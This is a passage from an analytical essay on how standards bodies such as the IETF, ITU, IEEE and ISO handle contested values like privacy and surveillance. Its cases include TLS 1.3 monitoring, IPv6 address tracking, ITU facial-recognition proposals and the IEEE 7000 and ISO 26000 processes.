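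The IETF discussed the leaks' implications at a meeting that November and published its position six months later in RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014). Farrell and Tschofenig defined pervasive monitoring as widespread surveillance through the intrusive collection of messages or of data about them, such as who contacted whom. They used "attack" in a technical sense, to mean behaviour that "subverts the intent of communicating parties" without their agreement. The motive doesn't matter, because intelligence agencies, advertisers and criminals can all use the same techniques, and a protocol can't block the criminals while letting benevolent monitors through.

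That last argument is about engineering, but the definition contains a value judgement. It puts the wishes of the people communicating ahead of the wishes of anyone who wants to watch them, including a government with a lawful reason. The IETF did not claim that its protocols could settle the whole matter, and left the legal and political questions to others.

Anyone writing an IETF specification now has to be able to explain, if asked, whether pervasive monitoring is relevant and how the design deals with it. Farrell and Tschofenig did not define how much protection is enough. They expected the right balance to "emerge over time" from real cases, because network managers need to inspect some traffic and filtering spam requires scanning email.

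The IETF took about as long to adopt this value as it had taken to exclude wiretapping, which counts against the idea that a standards body must leave values out to agree quickly. But the value wasn't very contested inside the IETF, whose participants expressed "strong agreement" that pervasive monitoring was an attack, so the case is weaker evidence of what happens when a committee is evenly divided.

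### Data-centre monitoring and TLS 1.3

The next version of Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, soon tested this agreement. In older versions, a server could use a single long-term private key to recover the secret for every connection. Banks and other companies copied that key to monitoring equipment in their own data centres, which could then decrypt traffic to diagnose faults and look for fraud. Anyone who stole the key could also decrypt years of recorded traffic, so the designers of TLS 1.3 removed this method. Connections would normally use new temporary keys, which provide forward secrecy, meaning that a later theft of the long-term key would not expose old conversations.

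In September 2016 Andrew Kennedy of BITS, the technology division of an American financial industry association, asked the working group to keep the old method, but the group refused. Banks had built their monitoring around that method, and regulations required some of that monitoring. Andersdotter and Olejnik likewise attribute the industry's efforts to influence encryption standards to its existing obligation to monitor transactions.

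In July 2017, the cryptographer Matthew Green and several colleagues proposed another approach, in which a server would reuse a key meant to be temporary and share it with the monitoring equipment. Stephen Farrell and other opponents objected that nothing would confine the technique to a company's own data centre. A government could demand the shared key, and the person at the other end would have no reliable way to notice. A later proposal required the client's agreement, but participants at a meeting in London in March 2018 did not reach consensus to adopt it.

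The IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018, after more than four years of work and 28 drafts. Much of the final year went into making the protocol work with network equipment that broke connections using an unfamiliar version of TLS. The monitoring proposals were separate documents, and the banks were not responsible for most of the time the standard took. Leaving monitoring out may have saved time, since the working group would otherwise have had to decide who could hold the extra key and how to inform users.

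ETSI published its own variant within months. It first called the protocol eTLS and renamed it Enterprise Transport Security after the IETF objected. The server reuses a key and shares it with monitoring equipment, much as Green had proposed. An ordinary browser that supports TLS 1.3 can connect to such a server without its user learning that the connection lacks forward secrecy. The IETF had kept the feature out of its standard, but the companies that wanted it found another standards body. Whoever runs a server now decides whether to use it, and that choice is much harder to see than the public dispute over the standard was.

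### An address that followed the device

IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, shows what can happen when engineers make such a choice without a public dispute. An IPv6 address has 128 bits. Typically the first 64 identify a network, and the last 64 identify a device on it. In December 1998 the IETF published RFC 2464, which specified how a device on an Ethernet network could work out the second half for itself. It would use its MAC address, a 48-bit hardware number that the manufacturer normally assigns:

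1. Take the MAC address, for example 34-56-78-9A-BC-DE.
2. Insert FF-FE in the middle, which gives 34-56-78-FF-FE-9A-BC-DE.
3. Flip one bit in the first byte, which changes 34 to 36.
4. Attach the result to the 64 bits that identify the network.

A laptop with this number might have the address 2001:db8:1:1:3656:78ff:fe9a:bcde at home and 2001:db8:2:2:3656:78ff:fe9a:bcde in a café. The second half is identical, so a website visited from both places can recognize the laptop, even if the owner has deleted all cookies. The website can also use the first half to work out roughly where the laptop is each time.

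The rule gave devices the unique addresses they needed, even on the many networks that had no central server to assign them. Those unique addresses also made the devices trackable. The default was therefore also a privacy decision, made for people who had never heard of a MAC address and were unlikely to change the default.

Specialists soon noticed the problem, and in January 2001, 25 months after RFC 2464, Thomas Narten and Richard Draves proposed a remedy in RFC 3041. A device could generate random temporary addresses for its outgoing connections and replace them regularly. The extension was optional, though, and a device could keep its hardware-based address alongside the temporary ones. A 2007 revision recommended leaving temporary addresses off by default because changing addresses could cause problems for some applications. Microsoft turned them on in Windows anyway, so people's privacy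 depended partly on which operating system they used.

The IETF changed its general recommendation only in February 2017, with RFC 8064. Fernando Gont, Alissa Cooper and their colleagues advised against building a permanent hardware address into a network address. They recommended calculating the second half of the network address from inputs that include a secret number and the identity of the network. That half stays the same while the device is on one network, which helps administrators, but changes when the device moves to another.

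The correction came 18 years and two months after RFC 2464, and 16 years after the IETF had published a partial remedy. Some old devices still went on using the original method, because a new recommendation doesn't update them. Farrell and Tschofenig warned that revisiting a protocol's basic design late in the process is "very costly", and it is harder still once millions of devices use the protocol. There is no sign that leaving out tracking saved much time, since the 2001 remedy used random numbers and standard cryptographic functions that were already available in 1998.

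### Guidance on human rights

Two guides are meant to help engineers spot such effects before a protocol reaches the public. Ten Oever and Cath (2017) drew on IETF documents, observation of working groups and more than 30 interviews to write *Research into Human Rights Protocol Considerations* (RFC 8280), which includes questions for protocol designers about matters such as privacy, censorship and accessibility. *Guidelines for Human Rights Protocol and Architecture Considerations* (RFC 9620), by Grover and ten Oever (2024), updated the questions. Both documents come from the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), a sister organisation of the IETF that does research and doesn't set standards.

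One of Grover and ten Oever's questions is whether a user can reset a protocol's identifiers without disrupting its operation. If the engineers who wrote the 1998 rule had asked this, they would probably have found the tracking problem. Grover and ten Oever also use IPv6 as an example, but they understate what happened. They write that engineers "discussed" putting the MAC address into the network address, when the IETF had made this the standard method.

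Nobody has to answer the questions. The IRTF's *Human Rights Reviews* project describes its reviews of drafts as individual contributions that the reviewers hope authors will consider. Grover and ten Oever acknowledge that privacy reviews, "let alone human rights impact assessments", are not a standard part of protocol work. They add that a review during the last call is less likely than an earlier one to lead to significant changes.

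The available evidence suggests that few engineers have taken up the guidance in RFC 8280. Cath, in *The Technology We Choose to Create*, reports that advocates had "limited success" in getting engineers to use it. She interviewed 65 people and spent two years observing the IETF. Many participants believed they should not prescribe how people use their protocols and saw the human rights work as too prescriptive. Cath co-wrote RFC 8280, so she had no obvious reason to play down its influence.

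Northeastern University's *Human Rights in the Internet Engineering Task Force* is a larger study, covering 3,377 emails between participants from 1992 to early 2025 that contained the words "human rights". A language model scored each email as 1 if it supported building human rights into standards, −1 if it opposed this, and 0 if it was neutral or irrelevant. The average was 0.51 on the human rights group's own list and 0.14 on the IETF's general discussion list. Support had apparently not spread far beyond the people who were already promoting it. But the researchers measured opinions in emails, not changes to protocols, and an engineer who redesigns an identifier to prevent tracking may never mention human rights.

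### How much protocol design can protect

Mueller and Badiei (2019) offer a more thoughtful defence of the engineers' reluctance in *Requiem for a Dream*. They argue that human rights are mainly a political and institutional achievement that designing the right protocol can't secure on its own. According to ten Oever and Cath's summary, the computer scientist David Clark and his colleagues give three related reasons against writing rights into protocols: rights such as free expression are not absolute, technology is only one of the tools in disputes over them, and it is dangerous to make promises that engineers can't keep. Clark's group prefers designs flexible enough to produce different outcomes in different places.

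Andersdotter and Olejnik answer that laws and political goals already shape standards, since police take part in standards work on interception. They concede that a standard achieves little without political support. They cite Do Not Track, a setting that let people ask websites not to follow them around the web. European law encouraged the idea, but European data protection authorities did not help write the standard. Companies couldn't be sure that following it would satisfy the law, and the project failed.

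Mueller and Badiei's objection is a good argument against expecting a protocol to guarantee privacy. Randomising the second half of an IPv6 address doesn't stop a website from recognising someone who logs in, and the IETF's refusal in 2000 didn't stop governments from intercepting calls. The objection is a weaker reason to ignore values when designing a protocol. No court or parliament asked the IETF to put a permanent identifier in every address, and the IETF could remove it without anyone settling what privacy means.

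How early a committee looks for such effects also matters. The IETF publicly debated wiretapping for about seven months and pervasive monitoring for about six. A similar debate about hardware addresses in 1998 might have delayed IPv6 by some months, and some engineers would have resented it. But even a year's delay would have been short compared with the 18 years the correction took.

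## The ITU's two approval routes and its surveillance standards

The IETF argued about wiretapping and mass surveillance as each subject came up, but the ITU has a standing rule for politically sensitive subjects. Before it approves a Recommendation, the ITU decides whether the text has "policy or regulatory implications". Texts that do normally go through the traditional approval process, which includes a formal consultation of member states, and other texts normally go through the alternative approval process. Recommendations approved through either process have the same status.

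The alternative process is much faster. ITU's *About TSAG*, a page on the advisory group that oversees the organisation's working methods, puts approval at about nine weeks for an ordinary text and about nine months for one that might have policy or regulatory implications. Most of that gap comes from the way ITU designed the two processes, so it supports the speed claim less strongly than it appears to.

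### The traditional process

ITU (2024) lays down the traditional process in a resolution that its members revised in Geneva in 2022:

1. A study group decides that a draft is mature enough for approval, which ITU calls "determination".
2. The director of ITU's standards secretariat announces that the group will consider approving the draft at a coming meeting. Members must receive this notice at least three months before the meeting, and the text in ITU's official languages at least one month before.
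3. The director asks member states whether the group may go ahead. If less than 70 per cent of the replies are in favour, the group can't approve the draft at that meeting. If nobody replies, it can.
4. At the meeting, the member states' delegations decide, and a single opposing government can block the draft. A delegation with milder doubts can abstain or have its reservation printed with the text. It can also ask for more time, which gives its government four weeks to object.
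5. The director announces the result within four weeks.

Companies that belong to the ITU can take part in a study group's work, but only governments can answer the consultation or block the draft at the end. If a study group cannot agree, it sends the draft to the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly, which the ITU holds every four years.

### The alternative process

The rules for the alternative process appear in ITU's *Report of the second meeting of the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group* (2023). ITU approved the revised rules in January 2024 without changing how the process works.

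A study group first gives its "consent", meaning it considers the draft mature. ITU then posts the draft for a four-week last call, during which both governments and member companies can comment. If nobody comments, or the comments only correct typing errors, the Recommendation is approved without another meeting. If there are more substantial comments, experts try to resolve them and usually post a new version for another three weeks. If that version draws further comments, the draft goes to a study group meeting.

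If participants at that meeting fail to reach unopposed agreement, the draft still passes unless at least two member states oppose it. One government therefore can't block a draft by voting against it, though it could in the traditional process. But any member state at the meeting can declare that the text has, or may have, policy or regulatory implications, and the draft can then move to the traditional process. ITU's *About AAP* lists "Moved to TAP" as the tracking system's status code for such cases.

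This safeguard depends on the draft reaching a meeting. If a draft attracts no serious comment during its four-week last call, it does not reach one, and a government that missed the last call loses its chance to make the declaration.

### Where the extra seven months come from

ITU's *Standards approval* says the alternative process takes two months on average and can take as little as five weeks. ITU published the same figures in a newsletter in January 2006, so they probably describe the early years of the process better than its current performance. They also cover only the last stage, which starts when a study group considers its draft ready, so they exclude any time spent arguing about surveillance or privacy during drafting. Simcoe's figures for the IETF start with the first draft, so the two aren't comparable.

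The built-in deadlines account for much of the difference. The alternative process has a four-week last call, two weeks to compile the comments and a three-week review, nine weeks in all. The traditional process needs at least three months' notice of a meeting, and study groups don't meet often. Gary Fishman, then chairman of the advisory group, said in ITU's *e-Flash Talks AAP With TSAG Chair* that under the old system about nine months passed between meetings before the final stages of approval could begin. Some delegates then flew around the world to show, by staying silent, that they didn't object.

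Before 2001, uncontroversial ITU texts had to go through the same approval procedure as political ones. Lightwave's *ITU-T accelerates standards process*, an article in the trade press, reports that approval typically took nine months between 1996 and 2000. ITU introduced the alternative process in 2001, and ordinary texts soon took about nine weeks. Approval became faster because these texts no longer had to wait for a meeting, not because contested values had been removed from them.

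The two routes also handle different kinds of texts. In early 2025, the ITU listed drafts on the international telephone numbering plan and on the economics of connected devices under the traditional process. Governments have money and national control at stake in such subjects, and might argue about them for a long time under any procedure. Measuring how much time a group saves by avoiding policy would require comparing similar drafts and including the time spent writing them.

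Under the rule, people who keep policy out of a draft, or who persuade a study group that it contains none, get their text approved about seven months sooner, and no single government can veto it. Excluding policy saves time largely because the ITU created a slower route for drafts that involve it.

### How many texts take each route

When ITU was designing the alternative process, early estimates were that about 70 per cent of texts would qualify. Fishman consulted the study group chairmen and raised the figure to 90 per cent, which proved "pretty much on target". ITU was producing about 210 new and updated texts a year in 2006, so perhaps 20 of them went through the traditional process. ITU (2024) reported approving over 900 texts between 2022 and 2024 but didn't say how many took each route.

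The proportions are very different in the study group that works on security. The table shows how many drafts the group sent to each process at three meetings, according to ITU (2024) and two later ITU summaries.

| Meeting | Sent to the traditional process | Sent to the alternative process |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 8 | 6 |
| September 2024 | 5 | 15 |
| April 2025 | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 23 | 29 |

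The group sent 44 per cent of these drafts to the traditional process, far more than the roughly 10 per cent Fishman expected across ITU. Engineers who work on security evidently don't treat all of it as neutral. Most of their drafts still pass the extra scrutiny, and at the September 2024 and April 2025 meetings the group approved 14 texts through the traditional process and failed to approve two.

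The approval route also affects who can read a Recommendation. The ITU translates every Recommendation approved through the traditional process. Between 2022 and 2024, it translated only ten from the alternative process, all on request.

### What ITU counts as policy

The ITU's examples of texts with policy or regulatory implications are "tariff and accounting issues and relevant numbering and addressing plans", the traditional concerns of telephone administrations. The list is open-ended, so a study group can add other subjects, but it doesn't mention privacy or surveillance. A draft about cameras can therefore start in the alternative process unless someone objects.

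A member that wants to change the route must give written reasons and find another member to support the proposal before it can be discussed at the meeting. Members then decide by consensus if they can. Interpreting the phrase "policy or regulatory implications" is itself a value judgment. A narrow reading helps companies that want quick approval, while a broad one helps governments that want a veto. Neither reading gives much power to the people cameras record, since some of the governments with a veto are keen buyers of surveillance equipment.

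### Deep packet inspection

Network equipment normally needs only the address information at the front of a packet to deliver it. Deep packet inspection also examines the packet's content. Operators use it to find malicious software and manage congestion, and governments can use it to monitor or block what people read and write.

ITU approved its requirements for deep packet inspection, Recommendation Y.2770, at its assembly in Dubai in November 2012. We can't tell from this how ITU had classified the text, because a study group can send a draft to the assembly under either process. But the assembly is where study groups send drafts they find especially delicate or can't agree on.

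The most contentious function is an option to inspect encrypted traffic. In its *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, criticises this option as contrary to most norms and laws on private communication. ITIF adds that the standard "barely even acknowledges" any risk to privacy. The standard's example uses include identifying people who upload files through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system.

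The ITU made the inspection of encrypted traffic optional, which left the decision to whoever runs the network. Subscribers have no say in whether the equipment opens their messages, and they may never find out that it did. The standard excludes the contested value by leaving it as a setting for the user, but the "user" here is a telephone company or a government agency. The IETF also left interception to others when it refused to consider wiretapping, but unlike the ITU, it didn't write a specification for the equipment.

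It is hard to tell how much harm Y.2770 has done. ITIF says it is unclear who uses the standard, and if nobody does, it can't hide a choice from many people. Companies were also selling inspection equipment before ITU wrote any requirements.

### Facial recognition

In 2019 Chinese companies, including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom, proposed ITU standards for facial recognition and other kinds of surveillance, according to the Financial Times. ITIF, drawing on that reporting, describes a requirement to store each detected face's features, including race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars, in a database.

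A field for scars or birthmarks mainly helps distinguish one person from another, while a field for race lets the operator search for everyone the system has assigned to a group, which police need for ethnic profiling. If the standard requires the race field, every manufacturer that follows it will build products capable of that search, even for customers who never asked for it. A committee could remove the race field without deciding whether facial recognition is acceptable at all.

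The proposers also suggested uses for employers, who could check attendance, and for the police, who could examine people in public spaces or compare a list of fugitives with a database of the local population. Human rights lawyers objected that these suggestions went beyond technical specification into policy recommendations. If ITU accepted that objection, the traditional process would be the appropriate one under its own rules. But a study group that relied on ITU's examples about tariffs and telephone numbers could treat the same draft as an ordinary technical text.

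The displacement claim fits the race field well, because a political choice is easy to overlook in a data field and only ITU members can read the drafts. ITU's study groups department acknowledged that civil-society and consumer groups rarely attend the meetings. The claim fits the suggested police uses less well, because the proposers stated them openly in the draft. Outsiders missed them because they couldn't see the document.

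### The UN human rights office and ITIF

The UN Human Rights Council asked for a study of human rights and technical standards in 2021, according to CADE's *Digital standards*, an overview by a project that helps civil-society groups take part in digital governance. The UN human rights office published its report in 2023 and concluded that technical standards can support or undermine rights such as privacy and free expression, and that the people who write them often lack human rights expertise. High costs, technical language and closed documents keep many civil-society groups out of standards work. The office urged standards bodies to open up their work and assess its effects on human rights.

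ITIF took a different view in the comments it sent to the inquiry before the report appeared. It argued that governments impose their values on technology mainly through domestic law, so human rights advocates should concentrate on legislators. Because standards are voluntary, the United States and Britain could refuse to use a standard for ethnic profiling even if China got it approved. ITIF thinks companies would then ignore the standard because important markets wouldn't accept it.

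ITIF is right that a database field doesn't give anyone legal permission to use it. Countries can ban ethnic profiling whatever the ITU recommends, and those that don't can buy profiling software that follows no standard. But people whose governments want the equipment get little protection from this argument. A refusal in Washington doesn't stop a manufacturer from selling to police forces elsewhere, and a common standard can make it easier for those forces to combine equipment from several suppliers.

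ITIF's examples also weaken its claim that values belong in law and not in standards. It praises the IETF for treating pervasive monitoring as an attack and for refusing to consider wiretapping, but in both cases a standards body decided what its technology should protect. ITIF also says that human rights concerns aren't heard about at the IETF or ISO, although engineers and advocates have argued about privacy at the IETF for decades. CADE points out that ISO is working on biometric and surveillance standards with similar implications.

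Both sides want open participation, and ITIF recommends that governments bring human rights experts into standards meetings. But ITIF fears that more government control would make matters worse. ITU's traditional process gives some support to that fear, because sending a facial-recognition draft through it would leave the final decision to governments alone. ITIF overstates a little when it describes industry participation at ITU as "barely tolerated", because in the alternative process one serious comment from a member company is enough to prevent automatic approval.

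### The Seoul commitments

ITU, ISO and IEC have since moved towards the UN office's position, at least in what they promise. They issued a joint statement at the international summit on AI standards they held in Seoul in December 2025, committing to take the social effects of AI into account when they write standards and to deepen their understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other. They also promised to involve a wider range of people and to help more countries build expertise in AI.

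In the Seoul statement, the three organisations promised to understand human rights better, which is much weaker than requiring a human rights assessment of each draft before approval. A study group can therefore honour the statement and still approve a camera standard without asking who might be harmed. The statement also did not change ITU's sorting rule, which is in a resolution of the assembly. The assembly last met in October 2024 and isn't due to meet again until 2028. Until then, a member that thinks a surveillance draft raises policy questions will have to make that case for each draft, and on the alternative route it may have only four weeks to start doing so.

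## Standards that took values on: the IEEE 7000 series and ISO 26000

In 2016 IEEE began a series of projects to write standards about ethics. The first, IEEE 7000, covers how a company should consider ethical values while designing a product. Others deal with transparency, bias in algorithms and machines that nudge people. ISO had already tried something similar with ISO 26000, a guide to social responsibility that it negotiated between 2005 and 2010. Most of these standards were slow to write, as we would expect if the speed claim is right.

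### How IEEE 7000 works

IEEE 7000 is a process standard, which says which steps to take and record but not what result is good enough. The international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), has five processes:

1. Describe how the system will work and where people will use it.
2. Find out which values it affects, and rank them.
3. Turn those values into requirements.
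4. Look for ways each requirement could fail, and design against them.
5. Keep records that let other people trace the decisions.

Sarah Spiekermann, vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard, and Till Winkler, a member, explain in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (2022) that the second process relies on three questions. The design team and a broad group of people whom the system may affect first ask the utilitarian question, which is what good and bad effects the system would have if it were widely used. They then ask how it would affect people's character in the long run, and which of the affected values they think society must preserve. The standard also encourages a fourth question where the local culture has its own ethical tradition.

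Consulting people about how a product might affect values can produce a very long list. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) describes a trial at a telemedicine start-up whose business plan had anticipated 12 values. The people consulted named 467 possible effects on values, good and bad. Sorting these into 14 "core values", the ones that matter most for the product, took several days.

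Company leaders and representatives of the affected groups then rank the core values using seven criteria. For example, the affected groups should agree that the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm, and the leaders should be able to accept personal responsibility for the ranking. Other criteria concern the environment, the company's business mission and existing ethical guidelines.

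### Following privacy through the steps

Spiekermann and Winkler give the example of a fashion shop that wanted to track its older customers' location indoors. Students who had first read a list of common ethical principles named privacy as the most important issue. Another group skipped the list and talked to customers in the shop, who cared most about getting help quickly and were willing to share their location in return. The company might therefore rank helpfulness first, but it also has to check its ranking against the law, and data protection rules could move privacy back up.

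The table follows privacy through the remaining steps. The consent requirement is Spiekermann and Winkler's, while the numbering, threshold, threat and control are illustrations.

| Step | What the company records |
|---|---|
| Core value | 2. Privacy |
| One aspect of that value | 2.1 Informed consent |
| Requirement | 2.1.1 Customers can consent easily, and a layperson can understand the information at once |
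| Threshold | Nine out of ten test customers can explain what the app records |
| Threat | Customers press "agree" without reading |
| Control | Tracking stays off until a customer presses the help button, which has a one-sentence notice beside it |

The company records this chain in a "Value Register", so an auditor can trace the decision to keep tracking off by default back to privacy.

The threshold reflects a value judgment, and the company sets it. If it chose six out of ten instead, four in ten customers might be tracked without understanding what they had agreed to, and the company could still have followed every step in the standard. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend agreeing on minimum levels with the affected groups, since some companies will otherwise do as little as they can. The standard doesn't set those levels, and according to its published scope, quoted in iTeh Standards'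 *ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022* (2022), it gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness and privacy.

In the telemedicine trial, the company had to compare two products under the method, but the method did not determine which was better. Spiekermann and Winkler advised the company to put doctors' knowledge first and build a platform where doctors could help each other with difficult cases. The chief executive put equality first and chose a help desk that would refer any patient to a good specialist, whatever their insurance. The platform would have stored and shared more patient data than the help desk, but patients might have abused the help desk to get quick sick notes.

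IEEE 7000 therefore moves the choice of values from the committee to the company, as the displacement claim predicts, but it also creates a record of that choice. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend that executives sign a public statement of their priorities and that the register list who disagreed. What outsiders can see still depends on what the company publishes. The company also decides whom to consult, and the shop's sales assistants might have ranked the values differently from its customers.

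### How long the IEEE projects took

The table shows six projects in the 7000 series, with the time from project approval to publication in completed months.

| Project | Approved | Published | Time taken or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7000, ethical concerns in design | 30 June 2016 | 15 September 2021 | 5 years 2 months |
| 7001, transparency | 7 December 2016 | 4 March 2022 | 5 years 2 months |
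| 7003, algorithmic bias | 17 February 2017, and again on 21 September 2023 | 24 January 2025 | 7 years 11 months |
| 7007, a formal vocabulary for ethical robotics | 18 May 2017 | 12 November 2021 | 4 years 5 months |
| P7008, nudging | 15 June 2017 | Not published | Still listed as active in August 2026 |
| P7013, facial analysis | Before September 2019 | Not published | Working group dissolved on 19 December 2019 |

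IEEE normally gives a project until the end of the fourth calendar year after the year of approval. The authorisation for IEEE's *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* (2017) ran until December 2021, and new projects in a January 2025 list run until December 2029 (IEEE, 2025). By that rule, 7000 and 7001 were due by the end of 2020. The board approved 7000 in June 2021 (IEEE, 2021) and 7001 in December 2021 (IEEE, 2022). It approved the robotics vocabulary in September 2021, about three months early (IEEE, 2021). The bias standard was almost three years late.

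Uncontroversial projects also overrun. IEEE's *NesCom recommendations* (2025) include extensions until the end of 2027 for guides on transformer failures and on grounding power lines.

Two newer IEEE standards on similar subjects make a better comparison. IEEE (2023) sets functional, performance and security requirements for face recognition and took 2 years and 3 months. IEEE (2025) is a method for testing the fairness of machine learning and took 2 years and 6 months, about a third as long as the bias standard took. It presents widely used definitions of fairness and explains how to calculate the corresponding metrics, which probably leaves the choice between definitions to whoever runs the test.

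### Two projects that stalled

The facial-analysis project would have gone much further than the face recognition standard. According to StandICT.eu's *Inclusion and Application Standards for Automated Facial Analysis Technology*, its plans included demographic definitions for checking the diversity of training data and a rating system for contexts where nobody should use the technology. Biometric Update's *IEEE takes on biometric standards for facial recognition to avoid social harms* reports that Marie-Jose Montpetit, who chaired the group, said IEEE was moving from purely technical standards to ones that address society's concerns.

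Three months later the supervising committee dissolved the working group without objection. *Meeting #13 Minutes* (IEEE SSIT Standards Committee, 2021) lists the topics discussed as the project's authorisation, its leadership and its chances of making progress soon, and does not mention a quarrel over surveillance. The committee still wanted the work to go ahead. It planned to seek contacts at companies that develop facial recognition and to review whether to reword or withdraw the project.

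Less than a year after that meeting, IEEE approved the technical face recognition project under a different committee. The standard on how to build the technology was published, while the one on where not to use it stalled. This is weaker evidence for the speed claim than it first appears, because the facial-analysis group may have failed because it lacked a leader or interested companies. Companies have an obvious reason to help write technical requirements for their products, and much less reason to help rate the places where they shouldn't sell them.

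The nudging project began more optimistically, with about 30 people due to finish it by August 2019. It was originally going to set out typical nudges, which it defined as "overt or hidden suggestions or manipulations" meant to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. IEEE now describes it as a set of design processes, with documents to prove that an organisation has taken adequate steps to prevent harm. The project has become more like IEEE 7000, and after nine years it still hasn't produced a standard.

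### The negotiation of ISO 26000

ISO had faced many of the same problems on a larger scale. Its working group on social responsibility, led jointly by the Brazilian and Swedish standards bodies, began in 2005 and planned to publish in 2008. By May 2010 it had experts from 99 countries and 42 international organisations, according to ANSI's *ISO 26000 on social responsibility is approved for release* (2010). These organisations represented business, consumers and other interests. They had no vote, but ISO (2010) reported that the group's leaders reviewed their comments before sending the draft forward.

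The national bodies nearly rejected the text twice. In March 2009 an early draft received 46 of 69 votes, exactly the two-thirds it needed, according to *Analysis of the voting results* (2009). China, India, the Netherlands and the United States were among those that voted no. In February 2010 the next draft passed both of ISO's voting tests (ISO, 2010). It received 56 of the 71 votes from participating members, but 23.1 per cent of all votes were against, and the limit was 25 per cent. If two countries had switched from yes to no, the draft would have failed.

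The group then had to deal with 2,650 comments, according to ANSI's *ISO confirms international standard on social responsibility as final draft* (2010). ISO (2010) reported that 400 experts and observers applauded when the 100-page text reached consensus at a meeting in Copenhagen that May. In the last vote, in September, 93 per cent of participating members were in favour, and five countries, including India and the United States, voted against. ISO published the guide on 1 November 2010.

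Trade was one of the main subjects of dispute. Under World Trade Organization rules, a country that bases a regulation on an international standard has some protection against the charge that it is creating an unnecessary trade barrier. *ISO 26000 new standard for human rights*, published by the Institute for Human Rights and Business, reports that the United States argued against ISO 26000 providing this protection. The guide covered so much that governments might have used it to justify many kinds of import barriers. India feared that its exporters would have to follow labour standards that some could not yet meet.

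Other objections were political or practical. The guide would also apply to government departments and state companies, and Reuters Events' *After nearly a decade of wrangling, the ISO 26000 standard* reports that autocratic governments feared activists would use it to demand accountability. *Opinions of other organizations* reports that a European federation of small businesses opposed the 2009 draft because it thought small firms couldn't apply it. WWF International and Amnesty International's British section took part but later withdrew, so campaigners were less widely involved than the large number of participants suggests.

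Some accounts suggest that ISO weakened the wording to win votes. *The future International Standard ISO 26000, approved by 2/3 of countries*, a blog post by the supplier-rating company EcoVadis, links the wording to the need for consensus with emerging countries. That is plausible, given how close the votes were, but it doesn't establish that the group deleted a particular term in return for a particular country's support. Establishing that would require comparing the drafts with a record of the bargaining.

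### What took the time

Volunteer labour probably slowed the IEEE projects, since working group members receive no pay from IEEE and many have other jobs. But volunteers in the same position wrote the face recognition standard in less than half the time, so volunteer labour doesn't explain the difference unless their employers gave them more hours for the work.

IEEE 7000 and ISO 26000 each took a little over five years, although the IEEE working group had 43 members when it finished and ISO's Copenhagen meeting had about 400 participants. This suggests that wide participation does not by itself determine how long a standard takes. More participants may bring more disagreement, but they can also share the drafting.

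Novelty seems to explain the delay in IEEE 7000 better than moral disagreement does. The group writing the standard had to combine moral philosophy with systems engineering and invent a vocabulary that engineers could use. It received more than 1,000 comments and change requests in four rounds between 2017 and 2020. Some of the discussion was about terms, and the group chose "value demonstrator" where Spiekermann preferred "value quality". The transparency standard took just as long, although few people openly object to transparency, so moral disagreement was probably not the main cause.

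The fight over trade at ISO was largely a distributional conflict, like the commercial disputes Simcoe studied at the IETF. Values and money are hard to separate here, because a rule about decent working conditions also affects what a factory's products cost. ISO might well have finished the guide sooner if it had left out labour conditions, but it would hardly have been a guide to social responsibility.

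### Whether softer texts made agreement easier

ISO 26000 is not intended for certification, regulation or contracts, as EcoVadis explains. A buyer therefore can't demand an ISO 26000 certificate from its suppliers, as many buyers do with ISO's quality management standard. ISO decided before drafting began that the text would be guidance, so this was not a late concession to win votes. That decision probably made countries more willing to take part, though India and the United States still voted against the standard.

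The bias standard became softer during development. Its original scope, preserved in AI Standards Hub's *Algorithmic Bias Considerations*, was to help users "certify how they worked to address and eliminate" negative bias, and it explained what negative bias meant. IEEE's *P7003 Draft Minutes* (2022) contains a review of the project that lists removing the word "certification" and leaving bias undefined so as not to constrain how people used the standard. The scope that IEEE (2025) published no longer mentions eliminating bias and refers only to processes that help users "address issues of bias". However, IEEE still describes the standard's purpose in terms of certification.

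Despite these changes, the bias standard took longer than any other published standard in the table, though it might have taken even longer without them. The transparency standard sets measurable, testable levels, yet it took no longer than IEEE 7000, which leaves the levels to the company. Making a text less demanding may help a committee agree, but these projects don't show that it reliably saves time.

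### Use since publication

Evidence of use is thin and comes mostly from people with a stake in the standards. ISO and IEC adopted IEEE 7000 in November 2022 through a fast-track procedure, which gave it wider standing but doesn't show how many companies follow it. Spiekermann and Winkler report several case studies. The technology chief of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, told Spiekermann that the method would bring an "80–85% change" in how one designs a system, and that he would "definitely use it again". A change that large also means a lot of work. In the telemedicine case, Spiekermann and Winkler found that managers were less willing to change course once they had fixed the purpose of the business.

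Prestes and Houghtaling, who helped write the robotics vocabulary, say in *Beyond Industry* (2025) that people have cited it well outside the settings where technical standards usually appear. But a citation doesn't show that anyone built a robot differently.

ISO 26000 is older. ISO (2013) reported that an executive of Suzano, a Brazilian paper company, told a forum that the company used the guide. When Suzano built a pulp mill in Brazil's poorest state, it worked with the local community, and 60 per cent of the people involved came from the region. The company might have done this without the guide. National standards bodies kept the guide when they reviewed it in 2014. *Review of ISO 26000:2010* reports that twenty voted to confirm it, eight to revise it and none to withdraw it. Because nobody certifies compliance, there is no count of the organisations that follow it.

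### When countries want different values

Standards that include values can also make it harder for products to work across borders. In *Governing Through Standards*, Gonzalez Torres and Ali-Vehmas (2024) argue that standards inevitably carry values and that using standards to spread European values could create tension in international standards work. They propose a minimum set of shared values and would let each jurisdiction configure the rest, so that systems can still operate under different regulations. They criticise existing ISO and IEC documents on AI for relying on questionnaires and senior managers without considering such configuration.

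IEEE 7000 has no such minimum beyond the laws and agreements that a company must take into account. Two companies can follow it and build incompatible systems. Suppose the fashion shop shares a customer's location only after the customer presses the help button, while a supplier's software is built to receive a constant stream of locations. The software may not work, even if both companies have consulted widely and kept perfect registers. Spiekermann and Winkler warn of a related problem, which is that a company may have to give up preferred suppliers that won't open their systems to inspection.

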